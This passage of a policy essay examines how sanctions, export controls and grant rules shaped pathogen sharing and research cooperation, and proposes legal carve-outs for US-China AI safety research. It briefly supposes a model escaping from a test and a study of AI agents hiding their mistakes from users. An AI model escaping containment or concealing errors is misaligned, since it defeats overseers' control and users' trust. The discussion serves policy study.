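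Indonesia's refusal was probably lawful when it began. The health regulations then in force didn't cover influenza, and Fidler doubts that countries had shared viruses out of a sense of legal duty. Indonesia also appealed to the biodiversity treaty, which gives countries control over their biological resources. Fidler is less convinced by this argument because the treaty protects things a country wants to conserve, and everyone wanted to get rid of H5N1.

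The revised International Health Regulations took effect on 15 June 2007. They require governments to share "public health information" but do not expressly require them to share samples. The US argued that the duty also covered viruses. Others could reply that "information" means facts, not physical samples. An AI incident agreement could run into the same problem. A government might report that a model had escaped from a test but refuse to share the logs needed to work out how.

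Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. By then, the world had gone most of a year without a clear view of how the virus was changing in one of the worst-affected countries. This put everyone at risk, though as it happened, no H5N1 pandemic followed.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

On 24 May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which gave Indonesia much of what it had asked for. Countries are expected to quickly share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use them must provide benefits in return. WHO's *Influenza* (2024) explains that one standard contract governs exchanges between the network's laboratories, and another binds any company or institution outside the network that receives the viruses. Under the second, a vaccine maker, for example,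 promises WHO a percentage of its production during the next flu pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, most of which goes to strengthening poorer countries' defences.

After 15 years, WHO had signed more than 100 of these supply contracts and collected $350 million, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. If manufacturers made 4 billion doses, WHO would have some 440 million for countries that might otherwise get none. These contracts are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. The framework doesn't cover seasonal flu or other diseases, so it provided no COVID-19 vaccines. A government could also block the export of doses that a manufacturer had promised to WHO.

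Countries have mostly met their commitment to share viruses. In 2020 and 2021, 15 of the 17 countries that reported human infections with animal flu shared viruses with the network, and the other two had no material left to send. But most countries also shared viruses before 2011, so the framework can't explain all of this sharing.

It also can't force a powerful country to share. In August 2018 American health officials said that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another bird flu, for more than a year despite repeated requests. H7N9 didn't spread easily to humans, but it killed about 40% of the people known to have caught it (Fleishman, 2018, *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year*). Some scientists feared that the trade dispute would slow such exchanges further (Baumgaertner, 2018, *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*, New York Times). The dispute probably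 didn't start the problem, because China had stopped sending samples by the summer of 2017, a year before the first big round of American tariffs on Chinese goods.

### The unfinished pandemic agreement

Because of COVID-19, governments decided to try a similar bargain for other diseases. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

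Negotiators working on the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 WHO's members gave them another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries and the EU have proposed rival systems. Both include binding contracts, but they differ over who would hold the samples and genetic data, and when a company would start to owe something in return. More than 80 countries want to write complete standard contracts into the annex. The alternative is to set minimum terms there and let WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

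Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September talks raised these contracts. Negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, and whether to leave out influenza because it has its own framework. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, described a calm mood but reported no consensus. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

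### Medicine that Iran could buy but not pay for

American sanctions on Iran exempt most medicine, but a hospital in Tehran still needs a bank to send the money for a foreign drug. The US left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, and that November the Treasury added at least 37 Iranian banks to its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Foreign banks then had to decide whether a small fee for handling a lawful payment was worth the risk of American penalties.

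Many companies and banks refused to handle exempt trade with Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* found that a European company had refused to sell Iran special bandages for people with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear. Human Rights Watch also reviewed letters in which banks turned down exempt transactions. Some importers moved money through informal networks, which cost more, or bought inferior substitutes. Human Rights Watch could not verify patients' reports that the substitutes had harmed them. It concluded that the sanctions had almost certainly contributed to shortages, though the collapse of Iran's currency also made imports more expensive.

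Iran had faced the same problem in 2013, when a UN investigator found that financial sanctions were causing the exemptions to fail, especially for advanced medicines that only Western companies made, according to *Assessment of the Effects of Economic Sanctions on Iranians’ Right to Health*. The same failure under two very different American presidents suggests that the design was more at fault than the people running it.

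The US made matters worse in September 2019 by sanctioning Iran's central bank under its counterterrorism powers. A month later it offered a channel for humanitarian trade, but banks that used it had to send the Treasury detailed monthly information about Iranian accounts. Richard Nephew, a former State Department official, expected most people to see the channel as a way to gather intelligence for more sanctions. The checks had a reasonable purpose, since a government under sanctions may use medical trade as cover, but banks could avoid them by refusing the business.

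OFAC corrected some of this during the pandemic. On 17 June 2021, 15 months after WHO had called COVID-19 a pandemic, it issued three general licences, or standing permissions, for COVID-19 work with Iran, Syria and Venezuela (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Issues Additional COVID-19-related Sanctions Authorizations and Guidance*, 2021). The text in OFAC's *Publication of Covid-Related Web General Licenses* (2023) expressly covers research and clinical studies. The Iran licence also allowed transactions involving the central bank and permitted banks to process the payments.

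The Iran licence didn't cover equipment on the Commerce Department's control list or sales to military, intelligence or police buyers. An American scientist could advise a Syrian hospital on a COVID-19 trial, but still needed the Commerce Department's authorisation to send the hospital a device. OFAC renewed the licences in 2022 and 2023, and the last versions ran until 14 June 2024. Researchers planning a three-year study could not know whether they would be allowed to finish it.

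It is hard to know how much research the licences made possible, because nobody has to apply for a general licence and its use leaves little trace. Banks also did not have to take part. Human Rights Watch had already urged OFAC in 2019 to publish monthly figures on humanitarian licences for Iran. Officials who lack such figures can cite an exemption without knowing whether anyone uses it.

### American disease experts leave Beijing

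The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had worked in China for 30 years when it cut its Beijing office shortly before the pandemic. Greenberg (2020) obtained the agency's figures for *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*.

| CDC staff in China | Before the cuts | By the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 8 Americans, 39 Chinese | 3 Americans, 11 Chinese |
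| New disease outbreaks | 4 Americans, 10 Chinese | 0 Americans, 5 Chinese |
| HIV/AIDS | 1 American, 10 Chinese | None |

One of the Americans, Linda Quick, worked at China's disease control agency, where she trained Chinese outbreak investigators. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China’s Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*. The US National Science Foundation closed its Beijing office in 2018, and USAID closed its own in 2019.

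Politics was only part of the reason for the US cuts to programmes in China. A US official told Reuters that the White House had pushed agencies to make cuts there because it saw the relationship as one-sided. But Congress's special funding for outbreak work, which dated from the 2014 Ebola epidemic, also ran out in 2019, and China wasn't among the ten countries where the CDC planned to continue that work.

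Nobody knows whether a larger office would have warned the world sooner. Tom Frieden, a former head of the CDC, thought it might have. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters that "the problem was China" (Taylor, 2020, *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*). McNabb has a good point, since local officials accused a Wuhan doctor of spreading rumours when he raised the alarm on 30 December. An American adviser couldn't have overruled them, but might have heard from former trainees what the officials were keeping quiet. AI researchers also lose informal contacts like these when they can't travel.

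### Wuhan and the case for restriction

From 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 over five years to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH ended the grant in April 2020, a week after President Trump promised to stop it. The US health department's inspector general later found that NIH had ended the grant improperly and that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work well enough.

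That second finding is a serious argument for restriction. In one experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, mice infected with an altered bat virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said EcoHealth failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The institute didn't provide the laboratory notebooks NIH asked for, and in September 2023 the US health department barred it from federal funding for ten years.

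Nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory accident. NIH said the viruses in the mouse experiment were too different from the pandemic virus to have become it. The case for cutting off the Wuhan Institute of Virology holds either way, because a funder that can't see the records can't tell whether dangerous work is safe. A foreign AI laboratory that wanted help with risky experiments but refused to show its logs would deserve the same treatment. American scientists lost a partner that collected viruses in a region where new coronaviruses are likely to emerge, but what they would have learned from it is conjecture.

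A government may apply export controls even to a scientific paper meant for open publication if it thinks the method is dangerous. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published how his laboratory had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. He got the licence, and the paper appeared that June after a fairly short delay.

In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight if it could make pathogens more dangerous. Scientists disagree about which experiments should count as dangerous, but the order at least targets such work in places American officials can't inspect. The NIH policy of the same month was much broader.

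### The 2025 limits on money and data

On 1 May 2025 NIH stopped making new awards that included a foreign subaward, the part of a grant that an American institution passes to a partner abroad. NIH (2025) said that some institutions didn't report these payments accurately, and that it needed to track the money for national security. The halt applied to British and Dutch partners as well as Chinese ones. NIH made about 3,700 foreign subawards in 2024, according to Eos' *NIH Bans U.S. Scientists from Funding New International Partnerships*. It was spending about $500 million a year on them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH blocks US grant recipients from funding foreign collaborators*.

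NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, cited a Government Accountability Office report that found too little oversight. *Foreign collaboration* (27 UNIHTED, 2026), a newsletter critical of his leadership, points out that the auditors had closed the matter after NIH tightened its rules in 2024. Foreign partners already had to provide their notebooks and data at least once a year. The auditors' decision weakens the case for a sudden halt, but it doesn't show that every foreign laboratory was following the rules.

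In July 2025 NIH made an alternative arrangement for existing projects with human subjects abroad, because stopping a clinical trial can endanger patients. That September it announced a new type of grant that pays foreign partners directly. The first standard application deadline was 25 May 2026, and Granted AI (2026), a company that helps with grant applications, expected the first awards in April 2027. A researcher who needed a new foreign partner in May 2025 could therefore wait almost two years for the money.

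In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded scientists by STAT (2026), a health news site, 25% said the change had affected their research a great deal or a fair amount, and another 20% said a little. One scientist had begun writing proposals with Dutch colleagues in March 2025, but the plan fell through. Scientists who had lost a partner may have been more willing to respond, so the true shares could be lower. The survey also doesn't measure the effects on foreign laboratories.

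On 4 April 2025 NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and several other places from some of its databases, including a cancer database that Chinese researchers used heavily, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH tightens reins on subawards, ending the process for foreign recipients*. Large medical datasets can reveal things about patients, so there is a privacy argument for limits. But the ban is based on country, so a cancer researcher in Shanghai can't get access by proving that her project is harmless.

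Even unpaid collaboration can now create problems for scientists with NIH grants. NIH's *Reminder* (2026), issued on 27 May, says that most papers with a foreign co-author involve a "foreign component", which scientists must report. If a grant doesn't allow foreign components, its papers generally shouldn't have foreign co-authors. NIH says the definition is old and only its oversight has increased. Scientists who had never worried about the definition may still drop a co-author in Toronto, for example, to be safe.

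### The US leaves the WHO

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the US to leave WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19 and US payments he considered unfair. The order also ended US participation in the pandemic agreement talks. Within a week, the CDC had told its staff to stop working with WHO, although American scientists still joined WHO's flu vaccine meeting by video that February. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

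The flu network had relied heavily on American money. Before the pandemic, countries with CDC flu funding supplied about 71% of the specimens that WHO considered when choosing vaccine strains. The number of specimens tested had held steady even though the CDC had cut that funding by about three quarters per country over ten years. But countries had time to adjust to those cuts, and a sudden break could do more harm. It is too early to say whether the withdrawal has made vaccines worse.

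The supply contracts should survive, because WHO signed them with companies and not with the US government. An American manufacturer still owes WHO the doses it promised. AI testing bodies could sign similar contracts with developers. A contract between Britain's AI Security Institute and an American developer would stop the developer from dropping the institute merely because US officials had asked it to, though Washington could still block access.

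### Who has to say yes

The exemptions for Iran covered buyers and sellers, but the banks between them remained reluctant to handle payments. AI safety research also depends on intermediaries, such as cloud companies, university lawyers and conference organisers, and like NeurIPS they may find it safest to refuse. An exemption for AI safety would need to protect these intermediaries explicitly, as the COVID-19 licences protected banks, and officials would need to check whether the intermediaries were using it.

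A bargain like the flu framework gives people a reason to share. A developer that let foreign testers examine a model early could get their findings first, along with help fixing the flaws. This would suit developers of closed models better than those who publish their weights, because testers can already download the published models. The benefits should also come soon. A laboratory can use a bug report at once, whereas a government might not place much value on a share of vaccines in some future pandemic.

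H7N9 shows the limit of such a bargain, because China has a large vaccine industry and had less to gain from the framework than Indonesia did. The US and China are in a similar position on AI, because each has strong developers and can test its own models. They would need to offer each other something the other can't easily produce at home, such as early warning of a dangerous flaw in a model it hasn't seen.

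## Legal exemptions that protect research, and how they would apply to AI safety

The COVID-19 licences for Iran, Syria and Venezuela expired after three years. American law also has older, permanent exemptions for research and publishing. Although they were written for other purposes, they already protect most joint AI safety papers. They give much less protection to tests on unreleased models.

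### The Berman Amendment and the Iranian papers

Most American sanctions rest on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using that law to restrict publications and other "informational materials." Congress broadened the amendment in 1994, and the version in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* protects imports and exports of any information, in any format. Because the amendment limits the president's power, it applies to sanctions on named people as well as on whole countries.

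Espionage law still applies despite the amendment, as do certain export controls, including some meant to stop terrorism or the spread of weapons. The amendment's exception for export controls refers to two sections of law that Congress repealed in 2018, so lawyers have to work out what it covers now.

A dispute over Iranian papers showed how narrowly officials could read the amendment. The IEEE, an engineering society, tried to pay for a conference venue in Tehran. It learned that the payment would violate sanctions and asked OFAC which of its other activities might also violate them. In autumn 2003 OFAC replied that Americans needed a licence to edit Iranian manuscripts. In the letter, excerpted on a blog (Suber, 2003), OFAC gave reordering sentences and correcting grammar as examples of banned help, because editing might leave the Iranian author with an improved product.

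The IEEE kept sending Iranian papers to reviewers but stopped editing them, and it published about 30 unedited papers in a year, according to Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004). Most other American publishers carried on as before because they thought the Berman Amendment protected them. Berman agreed, and in March 2004 he told OFAC that its restrictions were "patently absurd".

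On 2 April OFAC told the IEEE that peer review and ordinary copy-editing were exempt after all. But the ruling did not protect unfinished works or substantive improvements to finished ones. It also still barred American scientists from collaborating with colleagues in embargoed countries such as Iran, including by helping to write their papers.

A senior OFAC official told Physics Today that the ruling applied to other publishers in a similar position. NeurIPS still refuses papers from SDNs, but it could therefore reasonably argue that reviewing them is legal. However, reviewers of AI papers often ask for new experiments, and OFAC might call that a substantive improvement.

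OFAC's view of unfinished work also affects model testing. Running tests for a sanctioned institute would probably fall outside the amendment, because the model's answers don't exist until the tests are run. But sending the institute a finished report of the results would probably be exempt.

Besides cutting editing, the IEEE had withdrawn e-mail addresses, database access and conference discounts from members in sanctioned countries, and most of its roughly 1,800 members in Iran left. More than 5,300 members elsewhere signed a petition against the measures. The April ruling didn't restore these benefits, and the IEEE's president said restoring them was the next battle.

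### A general licence for publishing

The ruling didn't satisfy publishers either. Later in 2004 a group that included university presses and the writers' organisation PEN sued OFAC, and a second suit followed on behalf of the Iranian author Shirin Ebadi. AUPresses' *The OFAC Lawsuit* reports that both cases ended favourably for the publishers in 2007.

OFAC had already conceded the main point in December 2004, when it issued *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, Iranian Transactions Regulations*, which added general licences for publishing with people in all three countries. The Iran licence still exists, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing* gives its text as of June 2026. It lets Americans write with Iranian authors, edit their work substantively and pay them royalties. The licence excludes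 the Iranian government but doesn't count universities and research institutes as part of the government, so a professor at a state university in Tehran qualifies.

The licence does not authorise services for developing software. An American and an Iranian may write a paper about an AI safety test together, but they can't rely on the licence to build the test together. This is a serious gap because in AI research the paper and the code are often part of the same project.

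OFAC later interpreted the licence broadly. When the IEEE asked about working groups whose members draft technical standards together, OFAC accepted in *Case No. IA-6489* (2005) that the licence covered their work because it led to a written document. By the same reasoning, Americans and Iranians could probably write a protocol for testing AI models together. But OFAC wrote these licences for embargoed countries, so they don't cover work with a Chinese company on the SDN list.

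### Research that anyone may publish

Export controls have a separate exemption for open science, which began as Cold War policy. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to this. President Reagan's directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), accordingly made it policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If federally funded research needed secrecy, agencies were to classify it, and to make that decision before awarding the grant.

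The directive allows other restrictions only where a statute provides for them. The Pentagon's ban on funding joint research with listed institutions meets that condition because Congress wrote it into law. The budget office's proposed rule for all federal grants is harder to reconcile with the directive. But a president can override a predecessor's directive, and researchers probably couldn't enforce this one in court.

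The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts such technology and software from export controls if the researchers intend to publish them and haven't accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption applies even when a partner is on the Entity List. Its wording dates from 2016. Pressure on open research in 2025 and 2026 came mainly through grant conditions, which can stop a project that needs no export licence.

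Software or technology loses its research exemption if researchers decide to keep it secret. This is a problem for AI safety because testers often keep dangerous results and test questions secret, as Canada's AI safety institute advises. A university that withholds such material as a precaution may therefore need a licence to share it with a listed Chinese laboratory, though it would not need one if it had published the material.

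Reviews before publication can cause the same problem. BIS lets a sponsor check a paper for patent problems, or for confidential information that the sponsor supplied, but it doesn't mention a company's review for dangerous details. If a developer could remove a working jailbreak from a paper, a cautious lawyer might conclude that the researchers weren't free to publish. The rule also allows researchers to submit their work voluntarily to the US government for review. CAISI could offer such reviews for safety papers, but a foreign body such as AISI could not give researchers the same protection.

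### The exemption for technical standards

BIS has already created one exemption because its restrictions were causing unintended damage. Companies agree on technical standards so that, for example, phones from different makers can use the same network. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers needed a licence to share technology with Huawei, which took part in the same standards meetings. Six days later BIS issued a temporary licence that let them keep working with Huawei on 5G standards. In June 2020 it replaced this licence with a rule that still covered only Huawei and its affiliates.

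Other listed companies attended the meetings too, so American firms stopped sharing information there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, which explains the rule of July 2024, acknowledges that standards bodies had begun to see the US as a poor place to meet. BIS had widened the exemption in 2022, but it still did not cover everyone under BIS restrictions. One organisation expected its lawyers to forbid it from attending any meeting where a listed company might be present. Another said it was missing timely warnings about cyber threats, a problem similar to the one safety testers face with Zhipu.

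The 2024 rule removed standards work from export controls. Participants may share ordinary technology and software, and some cryptography, with any company on the Entity List if the work concerns a published standard or one intended for publication. The exemption also covers testing products against a standard. BIS reasoned that losing American influence over standards posed a far greater security risk than releasing low-level technology.

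If a standards group wrote a public standard for testing AI agents, Americans could apparently share ordinary test software with Zhipu's engineers under this rule. They couldn't share more tightly controlled material, such as instructions for producing a pathogen. BIS took five years and several attempts to reach a workable text, even though the large American companies asking for one have more influence in Washington than AI safety researchers do.

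### The US–China science agreement

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in January 1979, and for decades their successors renewed it every five years. In 2023 and early 2024 the two governments extended it by only six months at a time, and in August 2024 it lapsed. On 13 December 2024 they renewed it for five years, counting from August.

The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies. It also has stronger terms on researchers' safety and on access to each other's data. The White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, last updated in February 2024, includes AI and, specifically, technologies for making AI safer. If officials use that list, the new version excludes AI safety.

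The US-China Science and Technology Agreement sets general terms under which agencies can arrange projects, but it doesn't override the Entity List or get anyone a visa. American professors can write papers with Chinese colleagues without relying on it, as they could when it had lapsed. Its main use is probably political, because officials who want to approve a joint project on earthquakes or crops can point to it, though they can't easily do so for one on AI safety.

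### One project under all the rules

Suppose an American university, AISI and a Beijing laboratory want to study whether AI agents hide their mistakes from users. They plan to publish a paper, share test code, run tests on an American company's unreleased model and meet in person. The laboratory is on the Entity List but not the SDN list, and a private foundation pays for the university's share.

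The paper is the easiest part to exempt. Its results qualify if all three partners are free to publish them. BIS also treats a manuscript as published when it is sent to foreign co-authors with the intention of publishing it, so the partners can exchange drafts. If the Pentagon had funded the university's work, the Pentagon's ban would apply unless it granted a waiver.

Code that the team has published, or is about to publish, is also exempt. But the team may want to keep some questions secret permanently. The university can usually send ordinary questions of this kind to AISI without a licence. It would need a licence to send them to the Beijing laboratory, unless the partners were using them to develop a testing standard for publication.

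The unreleased model is the hardest part. The research exemption covers what a project produces, but BIS says it doesn't cover controlled technology released to make the research possible. AISI can run the tests if the company agrees and the US government doesn't object. The Beijing laboratory almost certainly can't, because leading American companies don't serve mainland China. A company that made an exception would probably need an export licence, which BIS would likely refuse.

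Sanctions law protects ordinary travel much as it protects information, but it doesn't oblige any country to issue a visa. London may be the easiest place to meet. The Beijing researchers would need British visas, and perhaps their own government's permission to leave. In London, they could discuss published results freely, but an American who opened the secret questions on a laptop there would be exporting them.

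| Step | With AISI | With the listed Beijing laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the paper | Exempt if everyone is free to publish | Exempt on the same condition; barred on Pentagon money without a waiver |
| Sharing code meant for publication | Exempt | Exempt |
| Sharing secret test questions | Usually needs no licence | Needs a licence, unless it is part of work on a public standard |
| Testing the unreleased model | Lawful if the company agrees and BIS hasn't restricted the model | Barred by company rules; probably also needs a licence that BIS would refuse |
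| Meeting in person | Lawful | Exempt for published material; visas or Chinese exit rules may prevent it |

The partners could avoid the biggest obstacle by dividing the work. The Beijing researchers could write questions for AISI to run on the model, since the Entity List doesn't restrict what they send to others. The three teams would agree beforehand which results to publish, and the Beijing researchers would learn nothing else about the model. They would have to trust results they couldn't check, but that is better than taking no part.

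If the laboratory were on the SDN list instead, the university would probably need an OFAC licence even to write the paper with it. The Berman Amendment would still let the university send the laboratory a finished copy. AISI and the laboratory must also follow their own countries' export rules, so a plan that complies with American law could still break British or Chinese rules.

### Which topics rivals can share

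An exemption for AI safety would have to define which work it protects. As a starting point, Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of safety research against four risks: a joint project might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Better AI for everyone | Gain for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
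|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts they check | Possible when inspectors enter a data centre | A partner could hide a flaw in the checking tool |
| Protocols (agreed rules and good practice) | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Little, though governments may favour their own companies |
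| Infrastructure (shared software and computers) | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Limited, because partners can watch shared systems | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable: tampering or misuse |
| Evaluations (tests of models) | Mostly indirect | Possible through methods that bring out a model's best performance | High for hacking and weapons tests, low for bias tests | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing |

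Verification research suits international cooperation because it usually confirms a claim about an AI system without improving the system. For example, a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't make the model any better. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others would see.

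The greatest danger in verification is a hidden weakness that lets one side cheat. Developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make such a weakness harder to hide. Much of that work would already be exempt as published research, so new legal protection would matter more when inspectors want to use the tools in a real data centre, which is also when the security risk becomes serious.

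Protocols are low-risk because they record what both sides already know. A shared definition of an AI incident would be useful, for example, but the American and Chinese governments haven't published one for their new communication channel. The weakness of protocols is that governments can turn them into political documents or use them to favour their own industries.

Evaluations have a weaker case for exemption, partly because good testers try to get a model's best performance. Testers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival could use such techniques to make its own models more capable. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less of this risk, so a rule that excluded all evaluations from the exemption would be too broad.

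The study assesses risks and leaves the benefits to later research, so its ranking doesn't show which projects are most worth protecting. Protocols are safe partly because the partners share so little. A joint test of an unreleased model is riskier but may reveal a flaw that no protocol would. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend giving up on evaluations or infrastructure.

### What a carve-out should cover

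The exemptions already cover most papers and published code, so a new one should focus on what they don't cover. It should let safety researchers withhold dangerous details without losing their exemption for the rest of a project. It should also let them write protocols and papers with people on the SDN list, and warn any developer privately about a dangerous flaw. Such a warning can describe the weakness and the kind of question that exposes it without repeating the model's dangerous answer.

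An exemption for AI safety research should not cover model weights, training methods, or techniques that make a model better at hacking or weapons work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a difficult case because it makes models both safer and more useful. Researchers already publish a great deal about it, so excluding unpublished methods from the exemption would do little harm to safety.

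Governments could protect international AI safety research in at least four ways. They could issue a general licence covering anyone who meets its terms, approve a list of topics, approve named partners, or set up an international body by treaty.

| Design | Leaks of capabilities | False safety labels | Speed | Over-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General licence | Depends on what the text excludes | Users judge their own work | No waiting | Likely unless the text protects intermediaries |
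| Approved topics | Low if the topics are narrow | Users can stretch a topic's name | No waiting for listed topics, but new ones take time | Low for listed topics, probably high for the rest |
| Trusted partners | Low | Officials check partners, but not always their projects | Slow for anyone not yet approved | High towards anyone left out |
| Treaty body | Depends on what members share | Members can check one another | Years to create | Low once national laws exempt it |

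A general licence would help most researchers because they wouldn't have to apply for anything, so they could warn others about a flaw immediately. This matters more now because BIS has become slower at processing applications since the start of 2025, partly because of staff turnover and a government shutdown, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

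A general licence trusts people to judge their own work, so a company could call ordinary product research "safety". The publishing licence avoids requiring users to prove a good purpose by allowing specific activities, such as editing a manuscript, and excluding others, such as developing software. An AI safety licence could likewise allow researchers to send a developer a description of a flaw, whatever they call their project. The developer could still use what it learns about why its model fails to improve the model, but the authorities could reduce this risk by limiting private warnings to serious dangers.

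Lawyers and banks may refuse to rely on a licence, as they did with the medical exemptions for Iran. The U.S. Code protects people from liability in court when they rely on sanctions rules in good faith, but it also covers things they didn't do, so refusing is still safer. A licence that named conferences, cloud companies and universities, with examples of what each could do, would make it easier for their lawyers to agree. The IEEE's experience supports this, since the letter of April 2004 left other publishers worried, while the later licence dealt explicitly with editing and co-writing.

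A list of approved topics is clearer still, and Bucknall and colleagues' areas could form its headings. But each area contains both safe and dangerous projects. "Verification" could mean a mathematical proof about a small program or a tour of a secret data centre. Officials could list narrower topics, but they would have to update the list often, and BIS's record with standards suggests they would fall behind. A general licence would work better if it listed topics as examples of the research it covers, not as limits on it.

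Limiting access to trusted partners makes sense for unreleased models, where one careless or dishonest tester can do serious damage. The US government used this approach in June 2026 for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI is an obvious candidate, but the Beijing laboratory in the example would have almost no chance of approval. Smaller independent groups would also struggle to get onto a list that officials draw up in private. Published criteria, fixed terms of several years and a right of appeal would make the list fairer and let testers plan their work. Approval should be required only for access to sensitive models, because researchers shouldn't need permission to write a paper.

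A treaty body would offer the strongest legal protection. Governments could exempt it by name, as the EU did for ITER in its sanctions on Russia. Such a body could run the kind of shared computing cluster for safety research that Bucknall and colleagues discuss. American and Chinese staff there could check whether a project was really safety research, though each side would worry about what the other learned. A larger difficulty is that a treaty could take too long to negotiate. Governments have spent years negotiating rules for sharing pandemic viruses, even though they all want to control them, and AI models change every few months. A treaty might be suitable for verifying a future agreement on AI, but researchers need protection sooner.

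A general licence combined with a list of trusted partners for sensitive models would therefore serve AI safety best for now. Most Chinese laboratories would still lack access to unreleased American models, which will disappoint critics of the current rules. But that access is the concession the US government is least likely to make, and demanding it could delay protection for papers and warnings.

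No single agency could write all of this. OFAC can license dealings with sanctioned people but can't change export rules. BIS would have to do that, and the Pentagon would have to grant waivers so that researchers it funds could take part. The agencies should put their promises in writing. According to Miller Chevalier, BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that included controls on some model weights, but the text was still in the regulations more than a year later. Companies can ignore the rule only as long as BIS chooses not to enforce it.

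The quickest improvement would be for BIS to confirm that its standards exemption covers published standards for AI safety testing. That would need no new law and probably no new rule. A listed Chinese company could then help write a test and discuss it with American engineers, whose lawyers could cite BIS's confirmation.
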